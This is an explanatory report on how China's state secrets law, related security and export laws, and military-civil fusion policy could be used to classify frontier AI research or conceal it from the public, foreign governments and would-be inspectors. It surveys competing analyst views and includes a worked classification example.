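# China's state secrets laws and military-civil fusion as routes to secret frontier AI development

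## What the laws, the agencies and military-civil fusion are

China's state secrets laws let officials classify information, decide who may know it and punish those who pass it on. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, people, money and facilities between civilian and military bodies. Both are older than the large AI models of the 2020s. They are relevant to whether China could train its most capable models in secret, which matters to foreign governments and to anyone who hopes for international checks on AI.

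### Who trains frontier AI, and what outsiders see

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and also the work of training them. Engineers train such a model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months on huge amounts of text, images and code. Training produces the model weights, a set of learned numbers, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. A company may release an "open-weight" model, whose weights anyone can download online, while keeping secret what data it used and what stronger model it is training next.

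Private companies make the Chinese models that foreigners know best. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, names two very large ones, Kimi K3 from the start-up Moonshot and Qwen 3.8-Max from the internet group Alibaba, each with more than 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). State-backed laboratories, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, are largely publicly funded and release their own models. Universities do research and supply the companies with staff and sometimes founders. Seven universities, which foreign analysts call the Seven Sons of National Defence, have long-standing ties to the defence industry. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has its own institutes, including the National University of Defense Technology, and they publish some of their AI research.

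Much of this activity leaves traces that can be seen from abroad. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it. Researchers publish papers describing how they built their systems, often in detail. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, so it has to report its spending to investors. Large data centres need land, cooling and a lot of electricity, and are visible in satellite images. Staff go to conferences, change jobs and talk about their work. Companies leave most of these traces because they want customers, investors and recruits, so an organisation that needs none of those will leave fewer.

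### The four legal instruments

China's legislature passed the Law on Guarding State Secrets in 1988 and revised it in 2010 and 2024. Under Article 2, a state secret is a matter that concerns national security and interests, that officials have identified by legal procedure, and that only certain people may know for a set time. (The English translation in the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) has "a vital bearing" on security, but the Chinese has no word for "vital".) Article 13 lists the subject areas, which include defence, diplomacy, the economy and, most relevant to AI, science and technology.

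The seven areas are the same in the 2010 and 2024 texts, which NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) sets side by side. The 2024 revision added a lesser category, the work secret. Article 64 defines this as information that a state body or a unit handling secrets produces or obtains in its work, and that is not a state secret but would do some harm if leaked (Xinhua, *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法*, 2024). Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* notes that other regulations already protected work secrets, so the revision strengthened an existing idea. The 2024 law was still the latest version in March 2026, when Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, updated its translation, *中華人民共和国国家秘密保護法* (2026).

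Everyone in China has a duty to keep state secrets, but the law appears to require only state bodies and units involved with state secrets to set up a secrecy office or name a responsible person. Article 7 restricts the "authorities and institutions" that carry such duties to these two groups, and the law firm Morrison Foerster read the law the same way. *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, by the law firm WilmerHale, interprets Article 8 as imposing the requirement on every organisation, private or foreign-owned, even if it is unlikely ever to handle a secret. On the narrower reading, an AI start-up with no classified work must not leak secrets that come its way, but it does not need a secrecy office or a responsible person.

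The Data Security Law took effect in September 2021. Its stated aims include protecting national security and developing a data economy. It classifies data by the harm that a leak or misuse would do, with stricter rules for "important" and "core" data. Article 36 forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored on the mainland to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies unless the Chinese authorities approve (DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021).

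The legislature adopted the Counter-Espionage Law in 2014 and revised it in 2023. The law aims to prevent and punish spying, which it defines broadly. Under Article 4 of the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国反间谍法* (2023), a foreign organisation can commit espionage by stealing, buying or illegally obtaining state secrets, intelligence, or "other" documents, data and materials that concern national security and interests. An outsider can therefore break the law by collecting information that was never classified.

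Unlike the other three, the export catalogue controls the transfer of technology abroad, whether or not that technology is secret at home. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issue it jointly. Georgetown University's CSET translated the current version as *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). The catalogue has a list of technologies that nobody may export and a much longer list of technologies whose export is restricted. In October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 14 to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list, as Yicai Global reported in *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). These additions are a draft and are not in force. Chan counts 23 AI technologies among them.

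| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1988 | Legislature adopts the Law on Guarding State Secrets |
| April 2010 | First revision of that law, in force from October 2010 |
| November 2014 | Legislature adopts the Counter-Espionage Law |
| June 2021 | Legislature adopts the Data Security Law, in force from September 2021 |
| April 2023 | Revision of the Counter-Espionage Law, in force from July 2023 |
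| February 2024 | Second revision of the Law on Guarding State Secrets, in force from May 2024 |
| July 2024 | Cabinet revises the regulation that implements the secrets law, in force from September 2024 |
| July 2025 | Ministries revise the export catalogue, mainly for battery and metal technologies |
| October 2026 | Ministries publish the draft catalogue with 23 AI technologies |

### The agencies and the Party bodies above them

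No single agency enforces all of this. An AI company might deal with several of the following at once.

| Agency | Role under these laws | Link to the Communist Party |
|---|---|---|
| National Administration of State Secrets Protection, with local offices down to county level | Runs the secrets law: sets the detailed scope of secrets, inspects, investigates leaks | Doubles as the office of the Party's Central Secrecy Commission |
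| Ministry of State Security and its local bureaus | Leads on counter-espionage; shares in data security | Works under the "centralised and unified leadership" of the Party's Central Committee |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Coordinates the regulation of network data | Doubles as the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission |
| Police and sector regulators (industry, telecoms, education, science and others) | Enforce data security, each in its own field | Follow data policy from the Party's National Security Commission |
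| MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology | Issue the export catalogue | Ministries of the State Council, the cabinet |
| Central Military Commission | Sets the scope of military secrets and the PLA's own secrecy rules | Both a Party and a state body |

Officials of the secrecy administration may read files, question staff and hold equipment and documents as evidence, and they can order an organisation to stop using premises where secrets might leak. *China further enhances state secrets protection*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists these powers among those the 2024 revision expanded, though the firm expects little effect on the ordinary business of most multinational companies. State security officers have wider powers. With a senior officer's approval, they may inspect electronic devices and demand data, and their ministry can stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country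 if it judges that the trip could endanger national security.

In two rows of the table, the state agency and the Party office are the same organisation, which Chinese officials call "one institution with two names". The same senior Party leader, Cai Qi, heads both commissions. The Party has long controlled secrecy work (its Central Secrecy Commission dates from the 1940s), but the secrets law did not mention this until 2024. NPC Observer's chart shows no 2010 equivalent of what is now Article 3, under which the Party leads secrecy work and a central Party body sets strategy and coordinates major matters. The government of Mengcheng county, Anhui province, said in *新修订《中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法》自2024年5月1日起施行* (2024) that the revision wrote the principle that "the Party manages secrecy" into law. The State Council (2024) extended this arrangement to local level in its implementing regulation, under which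 local Party secrecy bodies lead the work in their own areas and follow the centre's plans.

Under Article 15 of the statute, the secrecy administration draws up the detailed scope of state secrets, alone or with other central state bodies, and the Central Military Commission does so for military matters. WilmerHale's conclusion that the central Party body itself decides what counts as a state secret is therefore not strictly correct, but the administration is that body's own office, which makes the distinction less important. If China's leaders wanted to make a line of AI research secret, they would not have to persuade an independent regulator. They would probably not need a new law either, since science and technology is already on the list of subject areas.

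### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is a policy, not a statute. Chinese governments have tried since the 1980s to bring the civilian and defence economies closer together. Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy in 2015, and two years later the Party set up a commission to direct it, with him as chairman. The exchange is meant to run both ways. The PLA can buy or adapt civilian technology, share laboratories with universities and recruit civilian experts, while defence firms can sell their inventions on civilian markets. In AI, foreign governments worry about the movement from civilian to military, because private companies have so much of the talent and experience.

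Military-civil fusion does not classify anything by itself, so selling the PLA an ordinary cloud service does not turn a company's research into state secrets. But under Article 41 of the secrets law, a firm must pass a review and obtain a secrecy qualification before it does weapons research or builds classified computer systems. Under Article 42, a state body that hires a firm for classified work must sign a secrecy agreement with it. As more civilian organisations take on such work, more of them come under the strict part of the law. This is the main way the policy could make Chinese AI harder to observe, but finding out how often it has happened requires evidence about contracts and institutions.

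### Hidden from whom

People who call Chinese AI work "secret" may mean that it is hidden from the public, that it is hidden from foreign governments, or that it would be hidden even from inspectors China had agreed to let in. Work can be secret in one of these senses and not in another. For example, a state laboratory might publish nothing and refuse to show an inspector its training records, yet appear plainly on American satellite images.

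A company can easily keep work from the public without a secrecy law by not publishing a method or not releasing a model, as American companies also do. A fall in the number of Chinese papers or open-weight releases would show that the public sees less, but commercial caution could explain it as well as state orders could.

Foreign governments are much harder to keep secrets from. An intelligence service can photograph sites from orbit, intercept messages, recruit insiders and follow shipments of chips, even if the laboratory publishes nothing. Classifying a project does not hide its building or power supply, but it does make it harder for foreigners to learn from staff what is happening inside. Staff in posts with access to state secrets need approval to go abroad and face prosecution if they reveal those secrets.

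Foreign inspectors would work in China by agreement, but no inspection scheme for AI training exists yet. Chan reports that China and the United States have made progress on AI safety dialogues and on a mechanism to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Neither gives foreigners access to data centres. Any inspectors who did come would soon face restrictions under the secrets law. Article 40 prohibits opening military zones or other secret sites to outsiders without approval from the responsible departments, and Article 37 requires anyone who gives state secrets to a foreign organisation to follow state rules. Neither article is an absolute ban. Beijing could approve access to a whole site or only to certain halls, so what inspectors could see would depend on its approval, unlike what a satellite can see.

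## The main views on whether Chinese frontier AI will become secret

Most of the public debate about secrecy in Chinese AI is about whether Chinese companies will keep releasing open-weight models and whether Beijing will let them. Withholding a model's weights is different from training it in secret. ByteDance, which created TikTok, does not release the weights of its Doubao models, but anyone can see that the models exist and try them. A project whose existence was secret would have no public product.

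Four views run through the debate. They overlap, and several of the analysts below hold parts of more than one.

### Officials can close any laboratory when they choose

On this view, Chinese AI is open because officials allow it, and they can withdraw that permission. The secrets law already covers science and technology, under a definition that WilmerHale considers broad, and the Party oversees how officials apply the law. Officials also have tools other than the secrets law. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), government agencies have begun to require some AI staff at Alibaba, the start-up DeepSeek and other private firms to get approval before traveling abroad.

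Graham Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, wrote that the Chinese government "certainly has the ability" to stop companies releasing weights, by legal or other means. He concluded that officials did not see the release of recent models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. If that is right, outsiders can infer from each open release what officials thought of that model, but very little about the next one. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke similarly argued that with the draft export rules of October 2026, Beijing is not cutting off the flow of models but is making clear that it can.

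The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* argues that China's slogan about openness is vague enough for Beijing to keep it while dropping open models. The slogan dates from 2017, and state media have since applied it to cloud computing, data sets and even chip designs. Xi (2026) drew on it in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, which called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing".

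On this view, openness would end abruptly. An expected release would not arrive, or a laboratory would go silent, with no new statute and perhaps no explanation. A company with no military work would be as exposed as a defence contractor. Webster thinks a cyberattack on Chinese interests or a demonstration that a model can help design a pathogen is a more likely trigger than political dissent, which the state already monitors closely. He adds that Silicon Valley estimates put leading Chinese models roughly six months behind American ones, so officials may expect the Americans to encounter any new danger first, leaving China time to block the next release. For businesses that rely on these models, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* recommends keeping a backup supplier and watching how the big laboratories release their next models.

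Webster does not forecast a closure, however, and the power to stop a release is not enough to make a laboratory secret. A phone call may be enough to stop a release, but a secret laboratory needs vetted staff, secured premises and money to replace the customers and investors it has lost. There is also some disagreement about how much the law has changed. The blogger Geotechnopolit, in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, argues that the 2024 revision mostly updated and clarified existing rules, and points out that it requires the scope of secrets to be "necessary and reasonable". But the secrecy administration applies that test itself, so the test may not restrain the leadership much.

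### Military-civil fusion has emptied the civilian label

A public comment by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, is one of the strongest statements of this view. It says military-civil fusion "will ensure the rapid weaponization of any private-sector innovation". The US House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) more soberly described fusion as drawing on civilian technology to support the PLA. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) uses the term "state instrumentalization" to mean that the Party itself wields AI systems. The Pentagon applies similar reasoning to individual firms in its list of Chinese military companies.

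If any civilian advance can pass to the PLA, whether a developer calls itself civilian matters little. A company could publish one model and adapt a stronger one for the military using the same engineers and chips, without needing a separate secret site.

The most detailed recent case is a joint investigation that the Republican chairmen of two House committees published on 20 November 2026 and announced in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The text from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) includes an annex on the developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and the PLA's Cyberspace Force, and a classified annex that the public cannot assess. According to the summary in ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), procurement records showed that the PLA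 sought servers that could run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. The investigation also found that the PLA has explored using Kimi and MiniMax models on isolated networks, and that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August.

DeepSeek's model weights are free to download, so a PLA unit that runs them on its own servers need not have had any contact with the company. The visits to Zhipu are stronger evidence because they suggest direct contact with a developer, but the investigators did not disclose what the visitors discussed. The committees were also more concerned with American dependence on Chinese models than with hidden training, and their main demand was to keep those models out of federal contract work and critical infrastructure. The claim that China is developing frontier AI in secret requires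 a further assumption, that companies make something for the PLA that they do not show anyone else.

Someone who takes that step would expect papers and open releases to continue while classified work grew inside the same companies, with the PLA getting models earlier than the public, or stronger ones. Signs of this work would appear in tenders, visits and staff lists. The view is hard to test because steady open releases are evidence against an abrupt closure, but a company doing hidden military work would also produce them.

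### Commerce and state policy keep most of the work open

Chinese officials say they want openness, and Chinese developers have given practical reasons for it. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) quotes a Commerce Ministry spokesperson as saying that "the vast majority" of AI technologies would remain freely exportable under the draft export rules.

Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, collect developers' reasons for releasing open models. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said the success of DeepSeek's open R1 model convinced the leadership that a company could become famous by giving its model away and still earn money from paid services. He added that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's API (online access to a model that runs on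 the company's own computers), so Zhipu had to be open to enter that market.

A shortage of computing power also pushes Chinese companies towards open release. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had five percent of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. Cheung and Wang argue that open release partly makes up for these gaps, because developers around the world improve the models and Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to the published weights. Webster notes that start-ups short of chips struggle to serve users while training their next model. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) describes the commercial plan as giving the weights away and selling the technology around them.

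Analysts also see political reasons for openness. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote that open models offer Beijing a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology, and that Xi was not ready to give it up. Openness also benefits the security services, which can use a public model in secret. Cheung and Wang point out that a ministry or a military unit that has the weights can run the model offline and train it further on classified data.

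On this view, only a small core would remain closed. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control at a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court convened in May 2026. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file with the regulator. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that bears on national security would stay closed, or be open only within a tightly controlled group. The proposal has no legal force, but by late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the same logic to the public.

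People who hold this view expect Chinese companies to keep releasing weights near the frontier, but with more paperwork. Schaefer, for example, expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. In October 2026, a state-media account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases (ChinaTechNews.com, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). On this view, a company that does close a model will usually do so to make money. Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, which Webster attributes to its interest in selling cloud services. Alibaba then released weights again with Qwen 3.8, and The Strategist gives Xi's speech as the likely reason. If so, the episode also gives some reason to doubt this view, because a company that opens a model to please the leadership would probably close one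 for the same reason.

Much of this case depends on China being behind. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for China's security, since few people have the computers to run the largest models at a dangerous scale, and the United States, which does, already has better models. That argument fails once a Chinese model takes the lead. Compliance Week expects Chinese regulators to start with controlled testing by agencies and trusted institutions, then allow monitored APIs, and to find open release the hardest decision. The closed core might also be large or partly civilian, because Chen's top level covers "national security", which Beijing interprets very broadly.

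### Rivalry pushes both countries towards secrecy

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to obtain a licence before any foreigner could use its Mythos and Fable models. The order applied even to foreigners on Anthropic's staff (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Less than four weeks later, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The options reportedly included simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones (FDD, 2026). RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) adds that officials might make stealing or leaking AI technology an offence under the National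 Security Law.

People who hold this view see the rivalry between China and the United States as the cause of secrecy, with Chinese law as a tool. They expect any government that thinks AI will decide its security to hide its best work, using whatever powers it has. The Trivium China Podcast describes Beijing as restricting the flow of Chinese models out of China and Washington as restricting their flow into the United States. Chinese commentators also compare the two countries. A Fudan University centre titled its account of President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence services *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), and Geotechnopolit likens China's work secrets to the "controlled unclassified information" that American agencies have long protected.

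If this view is right, the two countries should tighten their limits within months of each other, and China's should become stricter as its models approach American ones. Both countries should relax their limits if the governments reach a settlement, which would be surprising if China's legal system were the main cause.

Fear of misuse could also explain the same pattern. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) quotes Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego, who thinks China may make "the same calculation as the US" and judge models with Mythos's cyber and biological risks too dangerous to release. Two friendly governments could reach the same conclusion, so this explanation doesn't depend on rivalry. Who loses access could help distinguish the two explanations, because rivalry gives a government reason to shut out foreigners, while fear of misuse gives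 it reason to restrict its own citizens as well.

Rivalry can also encourage openness, because a Chinese company can gain customers by releasing open models when an American company withdraws from foreign markets. The Strategist notes that Z.ai released a large open model one day after Anthropic cut off foreign access to Fable 5.

### The questions on which the views part

- What can officials classify? If the secrets law reaches commercial research at a company with no state contracts, then any laboratory is open only by permission. If it reaches only what state bodies and their contractors produce, the amount of secret work depends on how far military-civil fusion has spread those contracts.
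- May model weights leave China? Export and data rules could stop a release without making anything a state secret. A run of approvals for models near the frontier would support the commercial view, and refusals soon after new American restrictions would support the one based on rivalry.
- Who could train a frontier model in secret? If only the large companies have the chips and engineers, a secret project has to go through them. If national laboratories or military institutes could manage alone, the companies could stay open while the hidden work went on elsewhere.
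- What would outsiders notice? Users would see within weeks that a major developer had stopped releasing models. They might never see a classified team inside a company that kept publishing.
- Could Beijing admit foreign inspectors? If the obstacle is Chinese law, Beijing could remove it by granting approval. If it is rivalry, much would depend on whether Washington opened its own laboratories in return.

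## How AI research can be classified under the state secrets law

Under Article 2 of the 2024 secrets law, AI research becomes a state secret only if someone identifies it as one by legal procedure. An official's view that it is sensitive is not enough. The procedure comes from the law itself, the State Council's 2024 implementing regulation, and the secrecy administration's detailed classification rules (*国家秘密定密管理规定*), in force since May 2025.

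The need for a formal decision gives researchers only limited protection, because investigators in a leak case can ask the national or a provincial secrecy office whether the information was a state secret (Article 53 of the law). The office has 30 days to answer and can take 30 more. A researcher might therefore learn only during a criminal case that officials regard an unmarked file as secret.

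### What officials can classify, and at what level

An AI project could fall under several of the seven subject areas in Article 13 of the National People's Congress' law, not only science and technology. The seventh covers anything else that the secrecy administration determines to be secret. Information in any of these areas qualifies only if leaking it could harm national security or interests. The headings are broad. The one for science, in English, is "secrets concerning science and technology".

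The secrecy administration sets out the details in scopes of secret matters for each field. Each scope has a directory that lists secret items with their level, term, permitted readers and the tier of government that produces them. Officials must use the exact level in the directory. Only the people concerned are given these documents, and under the 2025 rules a scope can itself be secret. A foreign analyst therefore can't look up whether, say, methods for training large models are in the directory for science and technology. This is probably the largest gap in what outsiders know about the law's reach.

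If a new technology meets the general tests in the law but no directory covers it, the organisation that produced it sets a provisional secrecy level, protects it, and reports it within ten working days (Article 25 of the regulation). The secrecy administration or its provincial office then has ten working days to decide.

| Level | Harm a leak would do | Usual maximum term | State bodies that can classify at this level |
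|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret | Extremely serious | 30 years | Central and provincial |
| Secret | Serious | 20 years | Central, provincial and larger cities |
| Confidential | Some harm | 10 years | Central, provincial and larger cities |

Officials can extend a secrecy term before it expires, and some directories set indefinite terms. Even ten years is far longer than any AI model stays at the frontier.

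### Who holds classification authority

Inside a state body, the person handling a document proposes its classification level, how long it should stay secret and who may read it. The head of the body, or someone the head has named, approves the proposal and keeps a written record of the legal basis. County governments and companies have no classification authority of their own.

Central, provincial and city bodies can grant others the authority to classify information. Under the 2025 rules, the grant must be in writing, normally lasts no more than five years, and can't be passed on. It can go to an organisation that regularly produces secrets, which the rules define as an average of at least six original ones a year over three years, or, for specified matters, to an organisation doing classified work for the body. An AI contractor could therefore be allowed to classify parts of its own work.

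WilmerHale criticises this delegation in Article 17 because it leaves everyone else unsure what is secret. The firm gives lack of time as an example of the "special circumstances" in which lower-level organisations might receive the authority, and Morrison Foerster also mentions urgency. The 2025 rules, which came later, do not list urgency. They let the secrecy administration or its provincial offices grant the authority when an applicant has no superior or no clear regulator, when the secrets span several fields, or when those offices see some other need. A private AI company might well have no clear regulator. In an urgent case, an organisation without authority is supposed to protect the information first and ask for a decision at once.

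NPC Observer's chart shows that central, provincial and city bodies could already grant classification authority under the 2010 law. The 2024 revision also let secrecy offices grant it.

### Derived classification

An organisation needs no classification authority to mark material that it derives from someone else's secret. Under Article 18 of the law, anyone carrying out or handling a classified matter sets the resulting material's classification level based on the original. The regulation requires this when the new material repeats the secret, involves the parts marked secret, or summarises, combines or elaborates on the secret. It also requires this when the original classifier has clearly required it. By-products that meet none of these conditions should stay unclassified.

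These categories suit documents better than AI. A model trained on classified reports may reproduce passages from them, but it does not summarise them in the ordinary sense. None of the three texts mentions model weights, so it is unclear whether the model would be classified too. A ministry could settle this when it classifies the reports by requiring any model trained on them to carry the same level.

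Data can also become secret in bulk. The 2025 rules deal with collections whose scale or precision makes them harmful to leak, even if no directory covers them. The holder must protect such a collection and report it to the central body responsible for the field, which decides. A training set assembled from many harmless government records could meet this test. (Whether it is also "important" or "core" data is a separate question under the Data Security Law.)

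### Lists, disputes and declassification

Every organisation with classification authority must keep a list of the secret matters it produces and file that list with the secrecy office at its own level. China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024) describes this requirement as one of the main changes in the implementing regulation. The list records which department or post produces each item, so it would show whether a ministry had an AI programme it considered secret, but it is an internal document.

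According to committee reports that Geotechnopolit translated, Chinese legislators and local representatives asked for the "necessary and reasonable" test in Article 15 to prevent officials from classifying too much. The law now also encourages officials to mark which passages or facts are secret. The 2025 rules require this for classified research projects where the secret parts can be separated, which should allow the rest of a project to remain open.

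The same rules forbid officials from classifying certain things, including matters that are already lawfully public, matters whose spread nobody can control, and trade secrets. The trade secret exclusion is important for AI companies, whose unpublished training methods are mostly trade secrets.

If a state body or a unit that handles secrets disagrees with a classification, it first objects to whoever made the classification. If that fails, the national secrecy administration decides on anything top secret or classified by a central body. Provincial offices decide the rest, subject to appeal to the national administration. Until there is a decision, everyone must protect the information at the highest level any party has argued for (Article 26 of the regulation). The article gives no role to courts or to outsiders such as a co-author abroad. Superior bodies and sector regulators can also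 correct a classification directly.

Officials who classify something they shouldn't, or fail to classify something they should, face discipline under Article 58 if the consequences are serious. The two mistakes formally count equally, but a leak is easier to notice than an unnecessary classification, so a cautious official will probably prefer to classify.

Since 2024, organisations have had to review their secrets every year instead of "regularly". They should declassify anything that no longer falls within the official scope or that would do no harm if released. Secrets also lapse when their term ends, unless someone has extended it, and official publication counts as declassification. Material declassified in any other way has to be reviewed again by the organisation before release.

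### Work secrets

Much of the alarm about the 2024 revision concerned work secrets, which are not state secrets. Article 64 requires them to be protected if a leak would have "certain adverse effects".

The final wording is looser than that of the October 2023 draft, which NPC Observer's chart prints beside it. Under the draft, organisations had to designate material as work secrets if leaking it would hinder their normal functions or damage national security or the public interest. Legislators dropped both the description of the harm and the explicit step of designation. The final article sets no levels, time limits or appeal procedure, and leaves the management of work secrets to separate rules.

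The implementing regulation filled part of this gap. Under Article 73, central state bodies define the work secrets of their own fields and file the definitions with the secrecy administration. Staff responsible for a serious leak face disciplinary action. It is unclear whether officials have issued the general management rules that Article 64 of the law calls for. Chinese agencies can circulate such rules internally, so the lack of a public text would not prove that the rules don't exist.

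WilmerHale fears that officials could interpret "work secrets" broadly enough to cover information from conventional research and due diligence, which would lead people to censor themselves. The blog Geotechnopolit replies that the clause is aimed at government staff, whom the Civil Servant Law of 2005 already required to keep work secrets. It attributes the general wording to a Chinese habit of leaving room for later rules, but concedes that the wording creates a grey area. It also points to a worrying precedent in the revised Counter-Espionage Law, which requires ordinary citizens and organisations to keep any counter-espionage work secrets they know.

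Geotechnopolit's reading of whom Article 64 binds is the more convincing one. The duty falls only on the two groups in Article 7, state bodies and units involved with state secrets. Local legislation, such as Henan province's *河南省保守国家秘密管理办法* (2025), in force since February 2026, covers the same two groups. An AI start-up outside these groups has no duty under the article. A company with a classified contract is probably covered, although the article's phrase "performing functions" fits a ministry better than a business.

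WilmerHale's fear about research is still reasonable, because a duty on officials also affects the people who talk to them. An official who risks discipline for a leak the law doesn't define will tell a researcher less about, for example, how a ministry tests AI models. The Counter-Espionage Law, which covers some unclassified documents, may also apply to a foreigner who obtains such material. Morrison Foerster takes a middle position. It thinks the revision mainly affects state bodies and enterprises with access to secrets, but advises multinationals to sort material they receive from government agencies and state-owned companies by sensitivity.

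### Secrets in science and technology

The Ministry of Science and Technology and the secrecy administration issued special rules for research, *科学技术保密规定* (2015). They predate the current law and appear still to be in force. They tell officials to classify a scientific matter that bears on national security and interests if a leak could do any of the following:

- weaken national defence or public security
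- reduce the international competitiveness of China's science and technology
- hold back long-term economic and social development
- damage the country's reputation, rights or foreign relations

The second test does not involve weapons. A training method that let a Chinese company match American models with far fewer chips would arguably meet it, because foreign competitors could copy the method. This test alone could cover much of unpublished frontier AI research.

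Officials may not classify science that is already public in China or abroad, or whose spread they can't effectively control. They also may not classify work that is not internationally competitive and has no bearing on defence or security. The 2015 rules also discourage classifying science as top secret, reserving that level for cases where a leak would do especially serious harm.

When research qualifies as a state secret, the secret part can include key know-how, parameters and processes, or a sensitive use of an otherwise open result. Members of a classified project must clear papers, patents and conference talks in advance, and the project should not normally employ foreigners. Employers may not penalize scientists in promotions and prizes because their results cannot be published. An invention classified as secret or confidential can receive a special secret patent if the classifying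 body agrees, but one classified as top secret cannot be patented.

Ordinary academic research is open by default. Under the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences' rules, a thesis is classified only if it comes from a classified project or involves state secrets. Supervisors of classified theses must divide the project so that students see as little secret material as possible. A student can therefore write about one component of a classified system without knowing much about the rest.

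### When a private company's own research can become secret

State funding alone does not make research secret. Under the 2015 rules, officials are supposed to consider classification when they approve a project, evaluate its results and accept the finished work, so they can classify research after it is done. Funders can also limit access to research without classifying it. A standard for research reports, *科技报告保密等级代码与标识* (2014), has a "restricted" grade between open reports and the three secret levels, which covers technical know-how and sensitive information.

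Classified contracts bring a company under the secrecy rules more directly. To do classified work, a company must have existed in China for at least a year and have no criminal record and no leak in the past year. The staff on the work must normally be Chinese citizens (Article 47 of the regulation). Those whose posts give them access to state secrets also become secrecy-bearing personnel, with limits on foreign travel. Some classified work doesn't require the formal secrecy qualification, and the state client then only has to check that the company is competent and can keep secrets. A list of qualified firms, even if one were public, would therefore miss some AI contractors. Outsiders know even less about military research, because the 2015 rules leave secrecy in defence science to separate regulations.

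A ministry may also give a company classified records for training a model. The company then has to protect the records and mark whatever it derives from them, even if it designed the model itself and paid for all the computing.

Research is hardest to classify under the law when it belongs to a company with no grant, state contract or government data. Under Article 19, state bodies and units handling secrets classify the matters they themselves produce. The law does not expressly allow a ministry to enter an unconnected company and classify its research. The exclusion of trade secrets also counts against doing so.

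Officials could still press a company to have its research classified. Under the 2015 rules, an organisation that produces technology needing classification must protect it and apply for a decision. An organisation with no superior body applies to its sector regulator or, if it has none, to the provincial science department. An official could tell a company that its new training method meets the competitiveness test and that it should apply. The company could answer that the method is a trade secret, which officials may not classify under the 2025 rules. Neither set of rules establishes which provision prevails when a trade secret is also important to national competitiveness. The secrecy administration, which helped write both sets, would probably decide.

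The law clearly covers AI work tied to the state, but it covers purely commercial work only by an indirect and contestable route. This is some evidence against the view that officials can close off any laboratory by classifying its research. It is weaker evidence about how a company would respond to pressure, since one that depends on regulators for permits might apply for classification without contesting whether the law covers its work.

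### A worked example

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou trains a large language model, and a grant from the provincial science department pays a fifth of the cost. The department does not classify the project. The company publishes two papers on its methods and releases the weights of a smaller version. A year later, a central ministry adopts the large model to look for weak points in the national electricity grid and has the company tune it on classified grid records.

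| Part of the work | Could officials classify it? | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| The two papers and the released weights | No, if the release was lawful | Nobody |
| The grid records and the weak points that the model finds | Yes | The ministry; the company marks what it derives |
| The ministry's use of the model for this purpose | Yes | The ministry |
| The version tuned on grid records | Probably | The ministry, or the company by derivation |
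| Unpublished methods from the grant project | Possibly | The provincial science department |
| The company's ordinary chatbot | Very unlikely | Nobody, unless it contains secret material |

The ministry would first consult its own directory. If the directory covered weaknesses in the grid, the official in charge would propose the level listed there, perhaps "secret", with a term of up to 20 years. As a central body, the ministry could approve this itself. If the directory didn't cover them, the ministry would set a provisional level and report to the national secrecy administration. It would then check that the company could keep secrets and, if the job included building a classified computer system, that it was formally qualified. The ministry and the company would sign a secrecy agreement before sharing any records.

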